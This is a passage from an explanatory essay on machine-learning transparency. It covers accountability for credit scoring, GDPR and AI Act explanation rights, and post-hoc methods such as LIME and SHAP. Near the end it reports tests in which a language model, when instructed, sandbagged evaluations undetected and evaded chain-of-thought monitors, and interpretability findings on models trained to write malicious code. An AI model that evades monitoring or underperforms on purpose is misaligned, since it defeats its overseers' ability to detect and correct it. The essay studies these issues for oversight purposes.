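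Unlike that experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) varied transparency, with 1,156 participants judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. One group saw which covariates had pushed each of the model's predictions notably up or down, and made better predictions than people without a model. But like every other group, they could not judge the model's accuracy and did not rely on it more when it performed better. The best predictions came from people who had to commit to their own estimate before seeing the model's, which fits the third apartment experiment.

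Both teams studied laypeople, and doctors or judges may behave differently. The apartment experiments also covered only one model, and an odd coefficient on bathrooms may be easier to miss than a rule that contradicts a doctor's training. Still, these results count heavily against the assumption that showing people how a model works will by itself help them use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that the coefficients did help them as researchers. They invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see the coefficient on bathrooms and knew it would make the model's prediction wrong. Like the pneumonia researchers, they were looking for faults in the model as a whole and had time to do it.

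### Could testing do the same job?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. They can often reach that end without interpreting anything, and treating interpretability as the one solution to many problems leads them to overlook the alternatives.

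Her argument also applies to most of Lipton's purposes. An analyst can find errors by testing the model separately on each kind of case, learn whether it will work in new conditions by trying it there and continuing to monitor it, and learn whether it improves decisions by running an experiment on the people who use it. Lipton partly agrees. He thinks that better measures of performance could close part of the gap between test scores and real goals, and he worries that doctors who insist on transparent models may hold back more accurate ones that would improve care.

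Krishnan seems to be right about people who use a model case by case. The apartment experiments directly measured whether people made better decisions, and the readable model gave them no advantage, although anyone relying on its readability would have expected one.

Her argument is weaker for the pneumonia model. Testing works for problems that someone already suspects, and the researchers rejected the neural networks because of possible problems they had not thought of. Some tests would also be unethical. Sending some asthmatics home would show directly how they fare there, but people might die, a risk that reading the model does not carry.

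Krishnan's defenders could reply that the analyst doesn't need a readable model for this. She could enter the same patient into the neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the predictions. Repeating this for all 46 covariates would take an afternoon. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on models simple enough to read. But the comparison is still a form of transparency under Rehill and Biddle's broad definition, because it gives useful information about how the model works.

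No test can replace transparency when the aim is to get ideas from a model. A scientist who wants hypotheses about pneumonia has to find out which patterns the model contains, and she can't get those from a high AUC. Rehill and Biddle similarly want analysts and decision-makers to learn from causal models.

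## Why does oversight call for transparency?

A borrower turned down by a model usually wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and, if so, who has to answer for it. Rehill and Biddle use "accountability" both for transparency towards the people subject to a policy and for the wider process of making people answer for their decisions. Following the political scientist Johan Olsen, they describe that process as a sequence in which those in charge provide information for an investigation, then explain or justify what they did, and then face consequences if necessary.

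The order matters because nobody can justify a decision without knowing how it was made, and imposing consequences before hearing the justification may punish the wrong person. An opaque model can interrupt the process at any point.

### From a refused loan to the person answerable

Suppose a nurse asks her bank for a loan. The bank buys credit scores from an agency and lends only to people who score at least 600. She scores 570, so the loan officer turns her down, although she has never missed a payment. She has moved house twice in the past year because her hospital transferred her, and without those moves the agency's model would have given her 620. In the agency's training records, most people who moved that often were in financial trouble.

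The investigation can fail for lack of information. The loan officer has only the score. The agency's analysts have the model, but it is a black box, so they can't tell by looking at it that the moves made the difference. Unless someone thinks to test the effect of the moves, the nurse will learn only her score, 570.

That number explains why the bank refused her but doesn't justify the refusal. To justify it, someone would have to defend counting the moves against her, perhaps by showing that people who move often repay less reliably. The loan officer can't defend this reason or give it up, because she doesn't know that the bank acted on it.

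Imposing consequences for an error requires tracing it to a person. In *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a survey of ethical problems with algorithmic decisions, Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues (2016) call this concern traceability. The loan officer followed a rule set by a manager, who relied on the agency's assurance that its scores predict default. Suppose the agency's figures had shown for two years that frequent movers repay as well as anyone else. Then the agency's head of modelling should have noticed, and the bank's manager should have asked about it. Failing to do so is ordinary negligence, but nobody can establish it before finding out that the moves affected the score.

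It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a model's error if the pattern it learned was sound until a hospital group suddenly transferred thousands of its staff. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. Nobody meets this condition when a machine learns its rules from data and behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Rehill and Biddle give a sudden shift in the data as an example of an error for which perhaps nobody was negligent.

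The gap is narrower than it first appears. Nobody foresaw this error, but anyone who works with such models knows that they can fail when conditions change. A manager still chose to use a model that nobody could inspect, and she can answer for that choice. Rehill and Biddle therefore want policy-makers to understand a model well enough to be held accountable for using it. Where errors can't be traced to a person, they would accept the model only if its benefits outweigh this drawback. The bank could also promise in advance to reopen wrongful refusals at its own expense, so that the nurse would get her loan even if nobody was to blame.

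Adding a human to the process doesn't by itself ensure accountability. A loan officer who approves scores she doesn't understand is responsible mainly in a formal sense. Rehill and Biddle also warn that an institution might choose a complex method to avoid responsibility for unpopular decisions.

Mittelstadt and colleagues treat unfair outcomes as a separate concern, since people can object to a decision's effects even when they know who made it and how. The nurse can't judge from her own case whether the bank's outcomes are unfair. Suppose the bank refuses 30% of women and 20% of men with equally good repayment records, because women in the area move more often for work. The model doesn't use sex, so each refusal could come with an accurate explanation that never mentions it. The difference shows up only when someone compares many decisions, so oversight needs information about groups as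 well as explanations for individuals.

### A right to an explanation?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers part of what the nurse needs. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

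Scholars disagreed about whether these provisions give people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) thought the regulation would create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) denied this in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They noted that the regulation mentions explanations of particular decisions only in its preamble, which is not binding, and they read Article 15 as requiring a general description of how the system works. Selbst and Powles (2017) argued in reply, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

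The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, CK's credit score was in fact good.

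CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, an Austrian court eventually found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR. The company had not given CK meaningful information about the logic of the automated assessment, or at least had not sufficiently explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this decision was unsure what the company must do in practice, so it asked the CJEU.

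The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

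The judges reasoned from the purpose of the rule, much as Selbst and Powles had done. People can't express their view or contest a decision without an explanation of it. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* stresses that the information must therefore relate to the individual case, so a leaflet about credit scoring in general would not be enough.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally excluded access to personal data where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't impose such a general exclusion in advance. A company that believes the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. As Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* points out, companies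 still don't have to disclose the algorithm itself to the people they assess.

The judgment doesn't require companies to use models that people can read. A bank that sent the nurse only its scoring formula would not comply, even if the formula were simple. An agency with a black box might comply if it told her which data it used and that she would have scored 620 without the two moves. She could then object that her hospital had transferred her.

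Lipton argued that if people are to contest a decision, its explanation must contain claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. The claim about 620 meets the first condition, because anyone with the model could run it again without the moves, but the nurse has no access to the model. Lipton also asked how anyone could prove that an explanation is correct and not merely soothing. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets helps with this only if the authority or court that receives the material can check it.

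It also matters who owes the explanation. The phone operator refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet calculated the assessment, and the Austrian court held Dun & Bradstreet responsible for explaining it. If the duty had fallen only on the operator, it might truthfully have said that it didn't know how the assessment was made. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* reports that credit agencies have refused to disclose how they weigh people's data. It suggests that this judgment and others, such as the CJEU's ruling in the SCHUFA case, may gradually change that.

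### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR rules still do not cover decisions in which a person plays a real part. If the loan officer considers the nurse's score along with her payslips and account history, the decision is probably no longer "solely" automated, even if the score was the deciding factor. The EU's AI Act goes further by imposing special duties on high-risk systems, which, according to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, include those that assess creditworthiness.

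Article 13 of the Act requires the supplier of such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the bank, to interpret its output, and to provide instructions for use. Article 86 gives the borrower the right to ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her, and of the main elements of that decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even with a human in the loop.

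Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, EU legislators postponed some of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Those sections include Article 13 but not Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus doesn't change the dates of duties it doesn't specifically address, so on paper, people have had a right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026.

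A borrower probably can't use that right yet. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date, including any credit-scoring system in use today, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that wanted to comply early might lack the information to do so, because its supplier doesn't yet have to provide the instructions required by Article 13.

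High-risk systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which applies even if their design never changes. Someone refused a benefit by an older system might have to wait until then for an explanation under these rules. A bank that bought a new system in 2028 would have to comply at once. Until these dates, the GDPR is the stronger basis for demanding an explanation, at least for decisions made without real human involvement.

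### Is transparency worth demanding?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers. We ask a loan officer for her reasons in everyday terms, not for a record of her brain activity, and they think similar explanations should be enough for algorithms. Lipton's observation that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency supports their view.

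This is a good argument against requiring that people be able to follow every calculation, and the CJEU did not require that either. But companies still owe people reasons. There are also grounds for holding a model to a higher standard than an officer. An officer who is unreasonably biased against people who move house may affect twenty applicants a day, and her colleagues may not share the bias, whereas a model with the same fault applies it to every applicant at every bank that buys the score.

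Models are also easier to test than human decision-makers. An analyst can change the address history in a file and rerun the model in seconds, but nobody can make an officer forget the original file before she reviews the changed one. If better answers about a model's decisions are this easy to get, it seems reasonable to expect them.

Ananny and Crawford (2018) raise a different worry in *Seeing without Knowing*. They argue that transparency can be disconnected from power, so that people see what an institution does and still can't make it change. CK's case partly supports their argument. She had a legal right and a final court decision in her favour, but the EU's highest court still had to rule on what the company owed her, and few people would persist for that long over 10 euros a month.

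Disclosure alone achieves little, so it should come with powers to act on it. The GDPR provides some of these by letting people contest decisions and complain to an authority. But powers are also of limited use without information. A regulator may be able to fine a credit agency, but she won't know whether she should if she can't find out how its model treats people who move.

Some protections don't require anyone to explain the score. The bank could offer everyone it refuses a second decision by an officer who hasn't seen the score. That might get the nurse her loan, but the agency would keep using the same model for the next applicant.

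Disclosure can also help people cheat. Lipton's borrower, who improved her credit score by asking for a higher limit, was no better able to repay. Borrowers can also open new accounts to have more in good standing. Lipton notes that FICO, whose scores many American lenders use, chose a logistic regression partly because people can interpret it. FICO and the credit agency Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings, and both suggest guides for improving them. If enough people raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, the scores will predict repayment less well.

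How serious this is depends on what people have to do to improve their scores. A borrower who learns that late payments count against her may start paying on time, which is what lenders want. Raising her credit limit changes only the ratio of debt to credit limit in the model. An agency that finds customers exploiting such a covariate may have a reason to replace it. Keeping it secret would mainly favour borrowers with well-informed advisers.

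Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, because fraudsters could use the rules to avoid being caught. Even there, a company can show its rules to an authority or a court without making them public, as the CJEU requires for disputed trade secrets. Explaining one decision to one person also reveals much less than publishing the whole model, although applicants who compared enough explanations could reconstruct part of it.

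### What documents can show without the model

An investigator can learn much of what she needs without looking inside the model. Ordinary records can show where the data came from, which tests the agency ran and who approved the cut-off of 600. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with an account of how and why people collected it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that trained models come with a similar short document describing their intended uses and their test results for different groups of people.

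The bank might have learned from a datasheet that the agency's records came from a period when most people who moved often were in debt. A model card might have shown that the score was less accurate for frequent movers. Neither would require the agency to publish its model or replace it with a simpler one. Records of who approved what are the best protection against a responsibility gap, because they show who decided to rely on the model before anything went wrong.

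Investigators also need access to such documents. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can request them through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the supplier or user where necessary. But the authority can pass on only what someone has written down, and the detailed duty to document high-risk systems is in the postponed sections.

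The nurse's case shows where documents are enough and where someone has to use the model.

| Question | What could answer it | Is access to the model necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency have her details right? | The stored record of her application | No |
| Who chose the cut-off and approved the use of the score? | A signed record of both decisions | No |
| Do frequent movers repay as well as other borrowers? | Repayment figures by number of moves | No |
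| Would she have got the loan without the two moves? | A second run with the moves removed | Yes, but only to run it |
| Does the model penalise anything else without good reason? | A general account of how it uses the covariates | Yes, and someone must be able to understand it |

An auditor can answer the third question from documents only if someone has already compared movers with other borrowers, or has kept the data needed to do so. The documents may also be out of date. If the agency retrains its model every month and keeps only the latest version, nobody can rerun the nurse's application on the version used on the day of the refusal. To check the agency's claim about 620, an auditor needs that version as well as the nurse's data.

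For the fourth question, the model can be a short formula or a forest of a thousand trees, as long as the auditor can run it. The last question is harder because nobody can list in advance everything that might be wrong, which is also why the pneumonia researchers rejected their neural networks.

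## Can a black-box model be explained after it is trained?

An auditor who can't understand a credit agency's model can still rerun a nurse's file with one detail changed to see how the output changes. Many post-hoc explanation methods automate this kind of test. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so an analyst can use the same method on a random forest, a neural network or a secret formula.

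The result is usually a number for each covariate that expresses its contribution to the model's output. Researchers call this feature attribution, because computer scientists call covariates features. The numbers are easy to produce but harder to interpret.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Even a model that nobody can summarise as a whole may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to build LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a single prediction in four steps:

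1. Make altered copies of the case, for example by deleting some of the words from a text.
2. Run every copy through the black box and record its output.
3. Give more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with only a few covariates, to the weighted copies.

The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. If f is the black box, x the original case and z a copy, the simple model g minimises

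Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original. The analyst chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

In the invented city, the earnings tree predicts 1,700 a month for a resident under 30 who speaks the language well. Suppose LIME uses the resident's case and one altered copy for each of the other groups. The tree predicts 2,300 if she is 30 or over, 1,300 if she speaks the language badly, and 1,500 if both are true. With a very large σ, all four cases count about equally. The simple model then gives being under 30 a coefficient of −400 and speaking well +600, the same as a linear regression for the whole city. With a very small σ, the copy with two changes hardly counts, and the coefficients become −600 and +400. Language looks more important in the first explanation and age in the second, although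 only σ has changed.

LIME can still find serious faults. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell whether newsgroup posts were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same quirk, so the accuracy score could not reveal the problem, as with the asthma rule. This time, however, the researchers did not have to read the model itself to find it.

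Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model may fit the black box badly even close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the linear model reproduces the black box's outputs on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. The method also cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch of the picture accounts for the label.

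### Dividing a prediction among its covariates

LIME's coefficients depend on the choice of σ and need not add up to the prediction. The Shapley value avoids both problems. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the participants. To apply it to a model, imagine that someone learns a person's covariates one at a time and updates the expected prediction after each. A covariate's Shapley value is the average change it brings, taken over every possible order:

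φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

F is the set of all covariates, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out covariate i. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the covariates in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the covariates in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) made this the basis of SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Most models can't run with a covariate missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people and averages the resulting predictions, without retraining the model. Some accounts, such as *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020), state that SHAP trains a new model for every set of covariates, but Lundberg and Lee describe that as an older technique called Shapley regression values. With the 46 covariates of the pneumonia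 data, the older technique would require about 70 trillion models, and only the one trained on all 46 would be the model that made the prediction.

For the good speaker under 30, the calculation needs four numbers.

| What is known about her | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,700 |
| She is under 30 | 1,500 |
| She speaks the language well | 2,000 |
| Both | 1,700 |

If her age comes first, it changes the expected prediction from 1,700 to 1,500, or −200. If it comes second, it changes the prediction from 2,000 to 1,700, or −300. Age therefore receives the average, −250. Language adds 300 when it comes first and 200 when it comes second, so it receives +250.

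The two values cancel out because her predicted earnings are exactly average. The Shapley values show two large contributions in opposite directions, which someone who saw only the prediction might miss. They don't show what she would earn if she were older, or even what the tree would then predict for her, which is 600 higher, not 250.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions for additive attributions:

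- The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, a property that later writers call completeness.
- A missing covariate receives nothing.
- If a model changes so that a covariate adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its value does not fall.

This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an arbitrary way of dividing up a prediction. But the proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for a covariate to be absent, and different decisions give different values.

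### Measuring importance for the whole model

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, but the auditor also wants to know which covariates the model relies on overall. Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced with random forests, summarizes this reliance. The analyst shuffles one covariate's values among all the people in the data, leaves the other covariates unchanged and measures how much the prediction error rises.

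The earnings tree starts with no error. Shuffling language gives about half the residents the wrong value, so their predictions are off by 400 if they are under 30 and by 800 otherwise. The average error over all residents rises to about 300. Shuffling age instead raises it to about 200, so the tree relies more on language overall. The figures don't show whether speaking the language well raises or lowers predicted earnings, or whether this differs between residents.

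### Several answers to the same question

Attributions depend on a baseline, the case or group used for comparison. The SHAP values above compare the good speaker under 30 with all residents. Comparing her with one group at a time gives very different results.

| Compared with | Prediction for that group | Age | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 1,700 | −250 | +250 |
| Good speakers of 30 or over | 2,300 | −600 | 0 |
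| Weak speakers under 30 | 1,300 | 0 | +400 |
| Weak speakers of 30 or over | 1,500 | −400 | +600 |

Every row follows the Shapley formula and adds up to the difference between 1,700 and the baseline prediction. The city could play down its use of age, without lying, by comparing her only with other people under 30, which would remove age from the explanation.

Correlated covariates cause a different problem. Suppose a simpler model ignores age and predicts 2,000 for good speakers and 1,400 for weak ones. In a second city, half the residents are under 30. There, 20% of those under 30 speak well, compared with 80% of the older residents. When language skill is unknown, SHAP can fill it in from all residents or only from residents of the same age.

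If the calculation draws on everyone, the young resident who speaks well gets 0 for age and +300 for language. If it draws only on people of her age, learning that she is under 30 lowers the expected prediction from 1,700 to 1,520, because most young residents speak badly. Age then gets −90 and language +390, even though the model does not use age. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way but offered the first as an approximation, so analysts who report SHAP values can mean either.

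Shuffling a feature's values across everyone in the data shows more directly what the model uses, but it can create people who don't exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of shuffled data that contain retired children. Since the model never learned from such cases, its output for them may be almost arbitrary. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that this makes permutation importance overstate the importance of correlated covariates in random forests. Shuffling only among similar people keeps the data realistic but, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out, it also changes what the method measures.

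As expected, explanations conflict in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. Even for the four-leaf tree, LIME ranks either age or language first for the same resident, depending on σ, while SHAP ranks them equally.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. The checklist would help an auditor decide whether two explanations really conflict, but it would be less useful to a borrower, who has no reason to know what a baseline is. A dishonest provider can also do more than choose a convenient baseline. Researchers have shown that people can build models for which methods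 such as LIME and SHAP return misleading explanations.

### What the impossibility results prove

Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, revised 2024), proved that attributions from any method that is both complete and linear can leave out what the user wants to know. Better reporting would not help in such cases. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both meet these conditions.

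In a simple example, a credit score depends only on income. An applicant who earns 2,000 a month scores 620, and the baseline applicant, who earns 1,500, scores 560. A complete attribution method has to assign the whole difference, +60, to income. Two models can both produce these scores, and therefore the same attribution, even if earning 100 more would raise the applicant's score by 10 points in one model and lower it by 10 in the other. So she can't learn from the attribution whether a small rise in income would help.

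Because attributions are linear, the problem extends to models with many covariates. Suppose we add to any model a function of income that is zero around the applicant's own income but not at the baseline. Income's attribution changes, but the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same. We can produce any attribution by choosing the right function. In the worst case, inferring the model's local behaviour from the attributions is no better than guessing at random.

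The argument requires models flexible enough to bend between the applicant and the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this requirement. Linear models don't, because a covariate has the same slope everywhere, and its Shapley value does reveal the direction of that slope. The theorem doesn't imply that a typical neural network bends this badly. A bank's model might be smooth enough for SHAP to be reliable, but the applicant can't learn that from the SHAP values.

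Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. This is good advice for the borrower, who only needs the bank to rerun her file with an income 100 higher. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask may still find attributions useful as a source of suspicions to test.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and reach a more negative conclusion. They consider all the models that would have made the same prediction for a given person, and call an explanation informative if it narrows them down to a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well a set of models could fit random noise. By this definition, SHAP is not informative for decision trees in general. It is informative for shallow trees, but people could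 probably read those without an explanation.

They infer that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. That seems right for a borrower who will only ever get the explanation, but it is too strong for someone who can check what the explanation suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues had no guarantee that LIME was informative about their newsgroup classifier, but they could check how often "Posting" appeared in the training data, and this confirmed the suspicion that the explanation had raised.

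*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, concerns models that the analyst retrains. Suppose a credit agency records both how often people moved and how many addresses they had, which are nearly the same thing. One version of the model may rely on moves, and the next, equally accurate, on addresses. A ranking of covariates that is faithful to each version would then change between versions, so it would not be stable. The analyst can avoid this only by leaving the two covariates unranked, but then the ranking is not complete, meaning that it does not rank every pair. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete at once. The analyst could average the attributions over many retrained versions, but the result would no longer describe the version that refused a particular applicant.

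### Can the methods be repaired?

Some replies give up a property that the theorems rely on. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness is too restrictive. They keep linearity and build attributions from simple models that output one inside a box of covariate values and zero outside it. In one version, a covariate's attribution is the average prediction when its value is fixed and all the others vary. For the good speaker under 30, this would give 1,500 for age and 2,000 for language. These figures don't add up to her prediction, but each has a plain meaning.

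*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for the internal parts of language models, is neither complete nor linear. Its scores matter only relative to one another, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that complete and linear methods can fail therefore doesn't apply to it, but this doesn't prove that the method works.

A more practical proposal keeps the existing methods and adds the missing information. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that providers state how far an explanation holds and how to read it. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects a loan applicant who has no savings. According to the basic explanation, she would have got the loan if she had savings of 100 marks.

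She might assume that larger savings would do just as well, and that the advice will still hold if other details of her life change. For a complex model, either assumption could be false. The card shows that larger savings would do just as well, as long as she does not open a checking account. It also shows that a new job or another dependant could change the decision, while her housing makes no difference.

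Such cards are the most promising of the repairs for people subject to a model's decisions, because they put the burden on the provider, who can examine the model. Günther and colleagues also construct a card for SHAP in medical diagnosis. It reports how stable the values are and whether they are informative about the prediction, which they aren't if the covariates interact strongly. But a card can't make a complicated model simple, and for some models it would have to warn the applicant that no general advice is safe. The applicant also has to trust that the provider calculated the card honestly, unless an authority can check it.

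### Reading what a language model writes

Attributing an output to named covariates works better for a credit-scoring model than for a large language model, which takes in thousands of words and can produce pages of text. Many large language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this reasoning is the easiest way to look for an explanation, and companies use automated monitors to search it for signs of misbehaviour.

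Lipton noted that people's explanations may come from a different process than their decisions, and the same difficulty applies to models. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) sets out a test for a simple kind of explanation, in which a model lists the outside information it relied on. The list can omit something that influenced the answer or include something that did not. The test averages the share of influential items that the model lists and the share of other items that it leaves out. A model that always lists everything, or always lists nothing, scores 0.5.

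Companies can't assume that a model's written reasoning will stay informative. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the new GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks.

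These results came largely from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The report therefore shows that a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than for Sol, but not that Astra misbehaves more.

Changes in how companies build models could make them even harder to explain. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI had used looped transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly, in Astra. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

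### Looking inside a language model

OpenAI concluded from its results that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Some researchers study the numbers inside the model instead. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for translating these lists into words.

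For each layer ℓ, the lens calculates how a small change in the numbers at one position, h_ℓ,t, would change the final layer's numbers at that position and later ones:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The average E covers many positions in 1,000 sample texts. Multiplying a new list of numbers by J_ℓ, then converting the result the way the model converts its final layer, ranks the words that the model is disposed to produce now or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general disposition to produce a word from whatever comes next in one text.

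When the researchers asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the request or the answer. They also examined two models trained to misbehave. In the one that wrote malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

A list of suggestive words could be a coincidence, so Gurnee and colleagues also altered the patterns behind them. When they suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. In some evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had represented the situation as a test. Removing the patterns behind those words could produce harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. Such experiments are better evidence than an attribution alone, because they test whether changing the supposed cause changes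 what the model does.

In its basic form, the tool finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Its output is mostly unreadable for roughly the first third of the layers, and it doesn't detect most of what the model represents. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which supports the method but not the larger claims about Claude. Outside auditors would also need access to a model's internal numbers, whereas LIME needs only its outputs. Even with that access, an auditor who found the word "secretly" would have a reason to investigate, but not finding it would be little reassurance because the tool misses so much.

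## Can a simple model take the place of a black box?

LIME, SHAP and the Jacobian lens all start from a black box that someone has already decided to use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that when a decision can do serious harm, courts, hospitals and lenders should instead use models that people can read, and that they would usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so.

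### Why Rudin rejects explanations

Her argument starts with a dilemma about any simple model offered as an explanation of a black box. If the simple model always gave the same output as the black box, nobody would need the black box, and if it doesn't, it is sometimes wrong. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person who receives it can't tell whether their own case is one of those.

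Two models can also give the same outputs for different reasons. COMPAS is a score, calculated by a secret formula, that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS never used it. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

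Even so, an approximation can inform people if they know how far off it is. Suppose a simple model agrees with a bank's black box on 90% of applicants. It might agree on all of the 80% who have a salary, but on only half of the 20% who are self-employed. Salaried applicants could then rely on it to predict the black box's decision, while for self-employed applicants it would be no better than a coin toss. If the bank reported agreement for each group instead of only the overall 90%, applicants would know how far to trust the simple model in their own case. Reporting agreement this way addresses the worry about errors, but not the worry about reasons, because agreement measures only whether the two models' outputs match.

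The dilemma also applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. The statement that the nurse would have scored 620 without her two moves is exactly true, but the agency still needs its model to score everyone else. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough, because people often have to combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know it is left out. With a readable model, they could see the omission at once.

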